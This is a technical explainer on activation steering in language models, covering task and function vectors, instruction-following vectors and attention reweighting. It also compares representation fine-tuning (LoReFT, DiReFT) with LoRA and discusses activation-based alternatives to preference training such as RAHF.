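The vector replaced the examples almost fully here, and its small lead on the 7B model is probably due to chance. Across all tasks and models, it kept roughly 80–90% of the accuracy that the examples gave. Accuracy fell much more on some tasks. LLaMA 7B capitalised every letter correctly with examples in the prompt, but only 60% of them with the vector.

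The vector can even override examples in the prompt. When Hendel and colleagues showed a model examples of turning verbs into the past tense, it gave the correct form 96% of the time. When they kept the examples in the prompt but inserted a vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

### Building a function vector

At the same time, Todd, Li and colleagues (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023) looked for the parts of the model that carry the task. They first averaged the last token's activation over many prompts with antonym examples and added the average to a prompt without examples. At the best layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, this produced the right antonym only 24.3% of the time. They suspected that a few attention heads carried the useful part, and found these heads in four steps.

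1. Run the model on 100 prompts with ten examples each and average every head's output at the last token. Do this separately for each task.
2. Shuffle the answers in other prompts, so that "big" might go with "wet" and the examples no longer demonstrate anything.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure

   effect = P(right answer with the head replaced) − P(right answer without).

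4. Average this effect over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest averages.

If replacing one head raises the probability of the right antonym on the shuffled prompt from 0.10 to 0.16, that head's effect is 0.06. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept the top 10 of 448 heads. They summed those heads' average outputs on a task to get its function vector, then added the vector to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the model.

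With no examples in the prompt, adding the function vector raised accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2-70B. These percentages count only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of the examples' benefit the vector preserved, which was a little over half for GPT-J.

The vector also works in text that looks nothing like a list of examples. GPT-J completed the sentence "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. With a vector for translation into French, it continued "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours".

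Todd and colleagues argue that such a vector does more than shift one word towards another, as in the "king" and "queen" example. If adding a vector v turned "big" into "small", it would also have to turn "small" into "big":

big + v = small and small + v = big.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives big + 2v = big, so v would have to be zero. The vector must instead cause later layers to compute the opposite. This fits another of their results, that adding the vector near the end of the model has almost no effect, because too few layers remain to do the computation.

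A vector can occasionally work better than examples in the prompt. Todd and colleagues wanted GPT-J to read a list of countries and name the capital of the last one. They took the vector for copying the last item, added the one for giving the first item's capital, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it was given ten worked examples of the full task. The same method failed for antonyms, scoring 7% compared with 25% for the examples. GPT-J was evidently poor at learning the capitals task from its prompt, which may explain the vector's higher score there better than any general strength of vectors.

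### Thirty-six models instead of a handful

These results came from a few, mostly early, model families. *Steering off Course* tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation to and from English. For each model and task, the paper compared the model's accuracy with the vector to its accuracy with five worked examples. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which the vector reached a given share of the accuracy achieved with examples.

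| Share of the examples' accuracy | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, after a search | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least three-quarters | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| All of it | 12% | 28% | 16% |

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) calls a task vector properly formed only if the model is nearly as accurate with the vector as with examples in the prompt, and more accurate than with neither.

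 If "close" means 90%, only about a third of the task vectors pass.

Even these figures overstate how well the vectors work. For function vectors, the search covered every layer, eight different numbers of attention heads and eight strengths, so a full grid for a model with 32 layers has 2,048 combinations. The reported score is the best one on a test of 50 word pairs, and with so many attempts it will be partly luck. A developer would have to choose the settings on one set of words and check them on another.

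The search revealed one likely cause of the variation, which is that Todd and colleagues' method assumes a small set of heads carries the task, and that isn't true of every model. On capital cities, the function vector for Mistral 7B v0.3 did nothing useful until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. The number of heads needed also depended on the task. Translation into English worked best with relatively few, while translation out of English needed 64 or more. Researchers have not settled on a number even for the same model. For Llama 2-7B, Todd and colleagues used 20 heads, while *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) used 100.

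The best layer and strength also varied. On average, post-training (the training that turns a raw model into an assistant) made function vectors work better and task vectors work worse. Task vectors worked better in larger models, and worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion weights or more.

Nobody has explained why similar models differ so much. *Steering off Course* compared design features of the models, such as the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size and type of attention, and found no pattern. It suggests that the amount and quality of training data may matter, but testing this would require training models that differ only in their data, which the researchers could not afford. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, a task that no such sum can express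 would give a poor vector whichever layer someone chose.

### Borrowing examples from another task

A vector could be more useful when there are no examples of the task to put in the prompt. In *Enhancing Cross-task Transfer of Large Language Models via Activation Steering*, Tang, Lv and colleagues (2025) build such a vector from a different task with plenty of labelled data. They noticed that adding worked examples to a prompt moves the last token's activation in nearly the same direction whatever the task.

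One method starts with source questions that are similar to many other questions but not to one another. The model processes each question twice, once alone and once after some worked examples, and the vector is the average difference between the two activations. The method then adds this vector to the last token's activation at one layer when the model answers a question from a new task.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the model scored 79.4% with no examples. The table shows its scores with help from three other tasks, given either as examples in the prompt or as a vector.

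| Source of the help | Most similar examples in the prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Easier science questions | 82.2% | 83.8% |
| News topics | 79.6% | 81.2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 79.0% | 82.4% |
| Average of all seven sources | 80.0% | 82.0% |

The vector from film reviews helped nearly as much as the one from easier science questions, even though film reviews contain no science. The vector therefore probably conveys something general, such as that a short answer in a fixed format should come next, rather than knowledge of the subject. Examples from an unrelated task can also distract the model, a problem the vector avoids. Randomly chosen news examples lowered the model's score to 77.6%.

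The gain is small, though. The scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests a test of 500 questions, so an average gain of 2.6 points would be about 13 more correct answers. The baseline also uses examples from the wrong task, so a user who can write five examples of the right one should try those first.

### A vector in place of an instruction

A vector can also be computed from an instruction. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) ran requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without an added instruction, for example to answer in valid JSON. They took the difference between the mean activations at the last token in the two cases and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction u.

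For instructions about format, they set the strength separately for each activation h:

c = (average of h·u on prompts with the instruction) − (h·u now),

and the edit is h′ = h + cu. Suppose prompts with the instruction average 8 along u. An activation at 3 gets a push of 5, and one that is already at 7.5 gets a push of only 0.5. The edit thus brings each activation to the level that the written instruction would typically produce, which should limit oversteering. It also suggests that the vector will add little when the instruction is already in the prompt and the model has registered it.

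Stolfo and colleagues tested whether a vector can replace a written instruction, using Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2. They used 163 format prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing only in lowercase. With no instruction in the prompt, the models met the requirement by accident about 10% of the time, and the vector raised this to about 30%. Writing the instruction in the prompt instead raised it to between 60% and 90%, depending on the model. Using the vector along with the written instruction clearly improved the rate further on two of the four models.

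The averages include instructions for which steering never worked. When no layer helped on practice questions, Stolfo and colleagues left the model unedited. When the prompt contained no written instruction, they found a useful layer for JSON only in Mistral 7B. A vector also can't specify details that change from one request to the next. For example, one instruction requires the answer to end with an exact phrase, and a vector averaged over many different phrases contains no information about which one the user wants.

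Length is easier to control because it is a matter of degree. Stolfo and colleagues made one vector for brevity and varied its strength. Asked for a film plot, Phi-3 wrote 324 words without steering, 81 at strength 20 and 23 at strength 40. They also gave it 200 requests with a written limit of one to five sentences. At strength 20, the model kept to each of the five limits more often than without steering. The vector shortens answers without targeting a particular number of sentences, and shorter answers are more likely to fall within any maximum.

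A vector built from just 20 prompts with an instruction to include a specific word made Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma use that word more often, whether or not the instruction was also in the prompt. The vector for "do not use this word" also made the word more likely, apparently because it mostly represented the word itself. Subtracting the vector for including the word was a much better way to exclude it. For example, a model told not to use the word "step" still wrote "By following these steps", but with the subtraction it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide".

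Steering lowered answer quality slightly, about as much as adding the written instruction did, though a few answers turned into repetition or nonsense. Stolfo and colleagues also applied two vectors at once, and compliance with both instructions improved. They added the vectors at different layers because earlier attempts to merge several vectors into one had mostly failed.

Vectors from an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model also worked on the base model it was tuned from. On the 2B model, they worked better than the base model's own vectors, probably because the tuned model represents instructions more clearly and tuning changes the weights so little that the same directions still apply. Most users could just run the tuned model. The transfer could be useful to a firm that has trained the base model for its own purposes and doesn't want to repeat the work, but Stolfo and colleagues did not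 test that case.

### Directing attention to the instruction

When a model doesn't follow an instruction in a long prompt, another remedy is to make its attention heads give the instruction more weight. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) does this with PASTA, a method that changes the attention scores while the model runs, based on which words the user marks as important.

Suppose an attention head gives 10% of its attention to the marked instruction and 90% to everything else. Dividing the weight on everything else by ten leaves 0.10 and 0.09, so after rescaling, the instruction has about 53% of the attention. This increases the influence of words already in the prompt but, unlike a steering vector, adds no information about the task.

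PASTA improved LLaMA-7B's accuracy by an average of 22% over prompting with worked examples, across four tasks that involved complex instructions, long texts or conflicting facts. LLaMA-7B had no instruction tuning, so it had a lot of room to improve, and a newer assistant may gain much less.

Later methods are designed to control how strongly the model emphasizes the instruction. SpotLight, a 2025 method by Venkateswaran and Contractor, keeps the instruction's share of attention near a target as the model writes each token. According to *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), SpotLight improves compliance but doubles part of the attention calculation and slows the model down. The paper also warns that too much emphasis on the instruction makes the rest of the answer worse. Its own method, DIRECTER, edits the stored keys and values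 and adjusts the strength at each token according to how plausible the resulting text is.

### When a vector is worth adding

For most tasks, a written prompt is a better choice than a vector. Function vectors and task vectors have mainly matched examples on tasks with one-word answers, such as giving an antonym, which a user can request in a short sentence. Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues wanted to explain how examples work, so they compared their vectors with examples or with a bare question, not with a written instruction. Stolfo and colleagues did test a written instruction, and it worked much better than their vectors. Prompting also worked much better than steering on *AxBench*.

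Replacing examples with a vector also saves little computation unless the examples are long. Ten antonym pairs are only about 100 tokens, and a server can cache them. A vector would save more if it replaced thousands of tokens of examples, but examples that long usually demonstrate complicated tasks with long answers, where the evidence for these vectors is weakest.

A vector or a change in attention makes more sense as an addition to the prompt, when the model breaks an instruction that the prompt already states clearly. Length limits and banned words are good candidates. A program can also easily enforce these by counting the sentences and asking the model to try again, or by preventing it from choosing a banned word. A developer should compare steering with those options too before searching for a layer and a strength.

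## Whether representation fine-tuning matches LoRA

A developer with labelled examples and a copy of the weights can train either an edit to the activations, as LoReFT does, or a LoRA add-on. LoReFT beat LoRA on *AxBench*, but that test mainly measured whether an answer mentioned a concept. *ReFT* (2024), which introduced LoReFT, reports that it also beats LoRA on tests of common sense and instruction-following while training 15 to 65 times fewer parameters. LoRA did better at arithmetic, and later experiments suggest that the two are about equally accurate when they edit the same tokens and are similar in size.

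### From swapping activations to training an edit

LoReFT grew out of the interchange intervention, an experiment for finding where a model represents a concept. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies an activation from the source run into the base run. If the model then answers as if it had been given the source input, the copied activation must carry the relevant information. Hendel and colleagues tested task vectors in much the same way.

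Copying a whole activation transfers everything in it. A more precise version swaps only the part that lies in a chosen subspace:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

Here h is the base activation and s is the source activation. R is a matrix with r rows, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Rh and Rs are lists of r numbers that give the positions of h and s within the subspace. The formula uses Rᵀ to convert the difference between Rh and Rs back to the full width.

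In the film-review example, let R have the single row (0.8, 0, 0.6). Rh is 0.6 for the sour review (0, 1, 1), and Rs is 3.6 for the glowing review (3, 0, 2). The difference is 3, so the edit adds 3 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) to the sour review and gives (2.4, 1, 2.8). The sour review now has the glowing one's value along R, and its middle number hasn't changed. In real models, researchers use gradient descent to find an R whose subspace is the one where a swap most often produces the answer expected from the source.

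When a customer asks a question, there is no source run to copy from. LoReFT therefore learns to calculate the replacement from the activation itself:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Wh + b replaces Rs, and training adjusts only R, W and b. If W were (0, 1, 0) and b were 2.6, the sour review's new value along R would be 1 + 2.6 = 3.6, the same as in the swap. A review whose middle number is 2 would get 4.6.

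Some earlier methods are special cases of this formula. If W is zero, the edit gives every activation the same value, b, along R. Stolfo and colleagues did this for format instructions, using one direction and an average instead of a trained b. If b is also zero, the edit removes the activations' components along R, as Zou and colleagues did.

### Which part of the formula matters

The *ReFT* paper also tests simpler versions of the edit. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of arithmetic problems, in per cent.

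| Edit | What it does | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| h + Rᵀb | Adds the same vector every time | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | Sets the subspace to fixed values | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | Adds an amount that depends on the input | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | LoReFT | 42.6 | 49.6 |

The trained steering vector in the first row scored about 11 points lower than LoReFT on the smaller model. Its fixed edits had half as many parameters and used settings tuned for LoReFT, so a fairer comparison might show a somewhat smaller gap. Still, letting the edit depend on the input seems to help a lot.

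Subtracting Rh, the step that makes LoReFT a swap, made no clear difference. This is what we should expect from the algebra, because

Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) = Rᵀ((W − R)h + b).

W can be any matrix, so W − R can be too, and the methods in the last two rows of the table can make exactly the same edits. They differ only in how training finds those edits. The idea for LoReFT came from interpretability research, but the swap itself doesn't seem to be why LoReFT works.

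DiReFT, a simplified version from the same paper, drops both the subtraction and the requirement that the rows be at right angles:

h′ = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

DiReFT's formula is almost the same as LoRA's. LoRA adds BAx to the output of a weight matrix, and DiReFT adds a similar product, plus a constant, to the residual stream. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows formally that, for any one activation, both LoReFT and DiReFT are equivalent to LoRA on an extra matrix that passes its input through unchanged. The practical differences from LoRA are where in the model the edit goes and which tokens it affects.

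### Layers, tokens and size

LoRA normally acts on every token the model reads or writes. The original ReFT methods edit only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and these edits affect the model's answer through attention. A developer must choose how many tokens to edit at each end, which layers to edit, the rank r, and whether the tokens in a layer share one edit.

The *ReFT* paper chose these settings for LLaMA-7B using 300 questions held back from the GSM8K training set. The search covered 1 to 11 tokens at each end, ranks from 8 to 64, four sets of layers and seven learning rates. Editing several tokens always worked better than editing one, but editing too many slowed learning. A higher rank didn't reliably help. The paper advises starting with all layers and a rank below 32.

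For a 7B model with activations of 4,096 numbers, a rank-8 LoReFT edit has the following parameters in each layer:

- R: 8 × 4,096 = 32,768
- W: 8 × 4,096 = 32,768
- b: 8

That makes 65,544 parameters per layer and 2,097,408 over 32 layers, or 0.031% of the model's roughly 6.7 billion weights. The LoRA add-on in the paper's comparison has about 56 million parameters (0.826%), 27 times as many.

That LoRA add-on was large, however. A rank-8 LoRA that changes two matrices per layer has 4.2 million parameters, only twice as many as LoReFT, and a lower rank would reduce the number further. The comparison shows that LoReFT can do well with few parameters, but not that LoRA needs many.

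The *ReFT* paper also reports a memory test of a much smaller edit, with 4,097 parameters applied to one token at one layer of LLaMA-7B. With this edit trained, the model reproduced the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without a mistake. It did much worse when the words were scrambled, and it could recall only up to 128 random tokens. The book probably appeared many times in the model's original training data, so the edit mostly had to trigger recall of text the model had already learned.

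### The 2024 results

The table compares both forms of ReFT with LoRA and with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that learns the size and direction of the weights separately. The instruction-following score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. The RoBERTa models have 125 and 350 million weights, far fewer than the other models. The remaining figures are accuracy in per cent.

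| Test | Model | LoRA | DoRA | DiReFT | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (8 tests) | LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| Common sense | LLaMA-13B | 80.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| Common sense | Llama 2 7B | 77.6 | 79.7 | 80.9 | 81.8 |
| Common sense | Llama 3 8B | 80.8 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| Arithmetic (4 tests) | LLaMA-7B | 46.9 | – | 40.6 | 42.6 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-13B | 51.1 | – | 48.0 | 49.6 |
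| GSM8K alone | LLaMA-7B | 37.5 | – | 24.1 | 26.0 |
| GSM8K alone | LLaMA-13B | 47.5 | – | 35.8 | 38.1 |
| Instruction-following | Llama 2 7B | 81.5 | – | 84.9 | 85.6 |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-base | 84.7 | – | 83.2 | 84.2 |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | – | 87.4 | 88.2 |

On common-sense tests, LoReFT beat LoRA by 2.8 to 5.8 points but DoRA by only 1.4 to 2.1. On LLaMA-7B, about half of its lead over DoRA comes from one test, HellaSwag, in which the model picks the best ending to a passage. LoReFT scored 93.1% on it and DoRA 84.8%.

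The average over the four arithmetic tests understates how far LoReFT trails LoRA. On one of them, AQuA, LoReFT scored 21.4% and LoRA 18.9% with LLaMA-7B. AQuA has five options per question, so guessing gives 20%, and probably neither method taught the model to solve the problems. On the other three tests, LoRA averaged 56.2% and LoReFT 49.7%.

In the instruction-following test, LoReFT scored higher than LoRA while training fewer parameters, equal to 0.0039% of the model's total against 0.1245% for LoRA. When trained on only 1,000 examples, about a sixty-fourth of the data, LoReFT scored 81.9%, matching LoRA trained on the full set. That run took 18 minutes on one graphics card. On GLUE, LoReFT and LoRA were roughly tied.

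### Whether edits to the prompt fade

The *ReFT* paper suggests that LoReFT did worse at arithmetic partly because the model had to write out its reasoning. LoReFT edits only the prompt's representations, so its influence should weaken as the answer gets longer, and the common-sense tests needed only a short answer. But LoReFT also did well on the instruction-following test, which involved long answers, so this weakening can't be the whole explanation.

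In *PreFT*, Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on worked solutions to GSM8K problems, using LoRA and DiReFT with a rank of 8. They trained two versions of each method, one that acts on every token and one that acts only on the prompt.

| Method | Every token | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.8% | 56.1% |
| DiReFT | 57.2% | 47.7% |

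Limiting DiReFT to the prompt lowered its score by 9.6 points, so LoReFT's weak GSM8K score in 2024 was probably due largely to the choice of which tokens to edit. LoRA also seemed to lose accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Limiting edits to the prompt also did more harm on longer texts. On Tülu-3, a general set of instructions and answers cut off at 2,048 tokens, limiting a rank-16 DiReFT edit to the prompt raised the loss of Llama-3.2-1B from 0.809 to 0.824. (The loss measures how badly the model predicts good answers it hasn't trained on.) On OpenThoughts, a set of reasoning examples up to 16,384 tokens long, the loss rose from 1.375 to 1.483, an increase about seven times as large. With rank-1 LoRA, the increase was about five times as large on OpenThoughts as on Tülu-3.

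Lanpouthakoun and colleagues got a more complicated result when they trained models to write texts of a requested length, from under 500 words to over 20,000. If the effect of a prompt-only edit fades, the model should gradually return to its old behaviour. The effect of prompt-only LoRA didn't fade, and it matched ordinary LoRA at every length. Prompt-only DiReFT made the model write far too much, and on most requests for 2,000 words or more, the model kept going until it hit the 32,000-token limit. DiReFT on every token didn't have this problem.

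They first suspected that LoRA lasted because it changes the keys and values that attention reads from the prompt. But LoRA worked just as well when they applied it only to the feedforward layers. Raising DiReFT's rank to 128 didn't help either. They now guess that LoRA changes how the model processes the prompt, including the requested length, while DiReFT adds a more general signal to write at length. The original LoReFT edits fewer tokens and wasn't in the writing test, so it might behave differently.

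### Scores copied from earlier papers

A more basic weakness of the 2024 comparison is that the *ReFT* paper trained and tuned its own methods but took LoRA's scores from earlier papers. Those papers may have used a learning rate that didn't suit LoRA, and they trained it for three epochs (passes through the data), while the *ReFT* paper trained LoReFT for six on common sense and twelve on arithmetic.

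The paper repeats its LoReFT runs with three epochs to check this. The common-sense score on LLaMA-7B fell only from 80.2% to 79.5%, so extra training doesn't explain LoReFT's lead on those tasks. The arithmetic score fell from 42.6% to 39.3%, which widened LoRA's lead from 4.3 points to 7.6.

Copying LoRA's scores from earlier papers can also favour LoRA. According to the *ReFT* paper, some earlier researchers may have tuned their settings on the test questions, which would make their scores too high. *ReFT* chose its own settings using separate questions.

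On GLUE, whether LoReFT beats LoRA can depend on where the LoRA score comes from. One example is RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. In the main comparison on RoBERTa-base, LoReFT scored 79.0% on RTE and LoRA scored 75.3%. In an appendix comparison on the same model, which takes LoRA's score from a different paper, LoReFT scored 79.9% and LoRA scored 86.6%. The higher LoRA score may come from picking the best epoch on the test data.

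This problem extends well beyond ReFT. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) reviewed 64 papers on methods related to Hugging Face's fine-tuning library and checked whether each documented a fair comparison between its new method and the main alternative.

| Condition | Papers that documented it, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Same starting model | 63 |
| Same data | 62 |
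| All applicable conditions, including parameter budget | 25 |
| Repeated training of both methods, with the uncertainty | 9 |
| Separate choice from at least three learning rates for each method | 7 |

Most of the other papers were unclear about learning rates. Some may have chosen them properly, but readers can't tell whether the new method is better or just better tuned. The *ReFT* paper has the same problem, since it tried seven learning rates for LoReFT and none for LoRA.

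Li, Lu and Liu also compared LoRA, DoRA and four other ways of changing weights. They chose a learning rate for each method separately and trained each three times. The methods often reached similar scores, though DoRA's average was higher than LoRA's in most comparisons. Their paper also cites research in which LoRA and its variants had similar best scores once each had its own learning rate. A well-tuned LoRA might therefore have come close to DoRA in the 2024 common-sense tests, and LoReFT's lead over LoRA would then be perhaps two points.

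Their experiment did not include ReFT, so it doesn't directly show how a tuned LoRA compares with LoReFT. They also measured how much worse a model gets at predicting ordinary text after fine-tuning. LoRA most consistently limited this kind of forgetting while keeping competitive scores. The main comparisons in the 2024 paper test models only on the kinds of task they were trained for, so a firm that needs its assistant to keep its other abilities would have to test for forgetting separately.

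### A comparison at similar size

The 2024 version of LoReFT also began training with random values in W, so its edit disrupted the model from the start, whereas LoRA's edit begins at zero. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues fixed this by starting W equal to R and b at zero, which makes the edit Wh + b − Rh zero at first. They also scaled the edit by 1/√r, which let them use nearly the same learning rate at every rank. In the old version, raising the rank sometimes made LoReFT worse.

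They then tried several learning rates for each method and let ReFT edit every token, as LoRA does. In one set of experiments, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for rank-1 LoRA and rank-8 DiReFT, which have roughly the same number of parameters. MATH is a harder set of maths problems than GSM8K, and HumanEval is a coding test.

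| Model | Test | Untrained | LoRA | DiReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 24.8 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 17.1 | 14.9 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HumanEval | 37.2 | 37.2 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 13.5 | 50.9 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH | 26.0 | 31.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | HumanEval | 10.4 | 23.8 | 11.6 |

The two methods were level on GSM8K, where LoReFT had trailed by 11.5 points in 2024. They were also close on MATH, although training barely helped Llama there. LoRA did much better at coding, but those scores were erratic. On Llama, it scored 50.0% at rank 8 and 25.6% at rank 32.

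Some of the GSM8K results are also hard to trust. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues list rank-8 LoRA at 53.5% in one table and 73.3% in another, apparently for the same experiment. If the higher figure is right, LoRA beats rank-8 DiReFT by about six points but uses about ten times as many parameters.

The fine-tuning results on Tülu-3 don't support the idea that ReFT makes better use of each parameter. On Llama-3.2-1B, rank-1 LoRA reached a loss of 0.805 with about 0.7 million parameters. LoReFT's lowest loss was 0.808, at rank 128 with about 8.4 million parameters. The difference in loss is tiny, but LoReFT used twelve times as many parameters.

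A lower loss didn't always mean better answers, however. When the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same data, rank-16 DiReFT averaged 52.7% across IFEval, MMLU and GSM8K, compared with 49.6% for rank-1 LoRA, which is somewhat smaller, and 48.9% for rank-4 LoRA, which is somewhat larger. On the 1B model, the order was reversed, with 17.5% for DiReFT, 17.7% for rank-1 LoRA and 19.0% for rank-4 LoRA. Neither method was consistently better in these results.

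### Evidence from other groups

The people who developed ReFT produced much of this evidence. Wu and Arora led both the 2024 ReFT paper and *AxBench*, and also worked on *PreFT*. They had reason to want ReFT to do well, so the results in favour of LoRA are more convincing than those against it.

Other researchers often repeat the 2024 claims. In their survey, Ostermann and colleagues rate LoReFT well on reliability, generalisation and precision. *HEFT* (2025), which presents a coarse-to-fine hybrid fine-tuning method, describes LoReFT as much smaller than LoRA and often better. Both cite the 2024 paper for these assessments, so they don't add independent evidence.

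Bao and colleagues trained steering vectors that beat LoReFT on the *AxBench* task and have about an eighth as many parameters as a rank-4 LoReFT edit. So even where LoReFT beats LoRA, a smaller trained edit may do better than LoReFT.

*HEFT* mentions two extensions of ReFT. FedReFT adapts it to training spread across many separate data holders, and CS-ReFT tries to stop learned skills from interfering with one another. The 2024 paper describes a similar earlier experiment, in which half of a subspace was trained to complete sentences in German and the other half to follow instructions. With both halves active, LLaMA-7B gave helpful answers in German. The paper shows only a few examples, and Ostermann and colleagues note that systematic tests of combined ReFT edits are scarce.

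### When editing only the prompt pays off

Prompt-only editing saves computation when a company serves many customers, each with their own fine-tuned version of a model. A server can process a whole prompt at once, but it generates the answer one token at a time. With ordinary LoRA, it has to load each customer's adapter again at every step. A prompt-only edit is applied only while the server processes the prompt, so it adds no work during generation.

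Lanpouthakoun and colleagues measured the saving with 512 sets of edits on Llama 3.1 70B. Prompt-only DiReFT processed 1.9 times as many tokens per second as ordinary LoRA. Prompt-only LoRA processed 1.87 times as many, so most of the gain on this model comes from applying the edits only to the prompt rather than from ReFT. DiReFT had a bigger advantage over prompt-only LoRA on a model with 0.5 billion weights, where it ran at 2.39 times the speed of ordinary LoRA and prompt-only LoRA ran at 1.63 times.

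The saving matters less to a firm with one fine-tuned model, which can merge LoRA into the weights so that it adds no computation at inference. As *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* explains, a LoReFT edit to selected tokens can't be merged, because the same weights apply to every token. For that firm, a carefully tuned LoRA is the safer first choice, especially if the model must write out long reasoning. ReFT is more worth trying when answers are short or when many customers need separate edits, provided the firm runs the same test on prompt-only LoRA.

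## Whether editing activations can replace preference training

LoRA and LoReFT usually train a model on examples of good answers, and LoReFT did well at teaching models to follow instructions this way. Developers normally train a chat assistant further on comparisons between answers, which is called preference training. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to get the same effect by editing activations. They have had some success with single traits, but the evidence that editing activations improves general helpfulness is much weaker.

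### What preference training does and costs

Preference training starts from prompts with two answers each and a judgement of which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. They usually assume that

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the weights to raise the scores. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, object that this takes a lot of computation, needs extra networks, depends heavily on the settings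 and can become unstable.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. For one pair of answers, *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) gives its loss as

−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]).

Here y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. The model being trained assigns an answer probability p, and a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the starting model, assigns it p₀. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one. The logarithms are 0.69 and −0.69, so the bracket equals 1.39 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626.

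Activation editing doesn't remove the need for comparisons. Any saving has to come from using fewer of them or from cheaper training.

### Representation alignment from human feedback

Liu and colleagues made the broadest claim. Their method, representation alignment from human feedback (RAHF), is meant to improve a model overall rather than change one trait. The single-model version has three steps.

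1. Fine-tune a model on the judged answers with two instructions, so that it links better answers with "You are a good, respectful and honest assistant" and worse ones with the opposite instruction.
2. Run the same question and answer through this model under each instruction, and subtract the activations to get a difference v for each token.
3. Train a LoRA add-on so that the original model's activations move by 5v at several middle layers.

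The two-model version fine-tunes one model on the better answers and another on the worse ones, then subtracts the second model's activations from the first's.

RAHF is more a different way of doing preference training than a replacement for it. It needs one or two rounds of fine-tuning before it can calculate v, and the finished model contains no steering vector because the LoRA weights reproduce the edit.

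The judged answers came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Liu and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B, which they had already fine-tuned on helpful and harmless conversations. In the table, AlpacaEval is the percentage of 805 answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. MT-Bench is GPT-4's average score out of 10 on 80 two-turn conversations. The last column is the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

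| Method | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the better answers | 73.5 | 4.77 | 55.9 |
| RLHF with PPO | 44.7 | 4.78 | 56.2 |
| DPO | 83.7 | 5.68 | 56.5 |
| RAHF, two models | 87.0 | 5.74 | 56.6 |
| RAHF, one model | 87.4 | 5.51 | 57.3 |

The single-model version of RAHF won about 30 more of the 805 AlpacaEval comparisons than DPO but did worse on MT-Bench. In 100 direct comparisons, human raters preferred its answers 41 times and DPO's 21 times, with 38 ties. They preferred the two-model version to DPO by 35 to 22, a gap that could be due to chance. RAHF beat PPO by a wide margin, but PPO scored far below simple fine-tuning on AlpacaEval, so the PPO run was probably a poor one.

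The comparison with DPO also used unequal data. Liu and colleagues trained DPO on one part of UltraFeedback, while RAHF used that part to learn the preferences and a second part to build the final model. PPO used both parts. The computation also differed because DPO trained only a LoRA add-on, though its reference model was the one RAHF had fine-tuned on better answers. These differences could easily explain a four-point lead on AlpacaEval.

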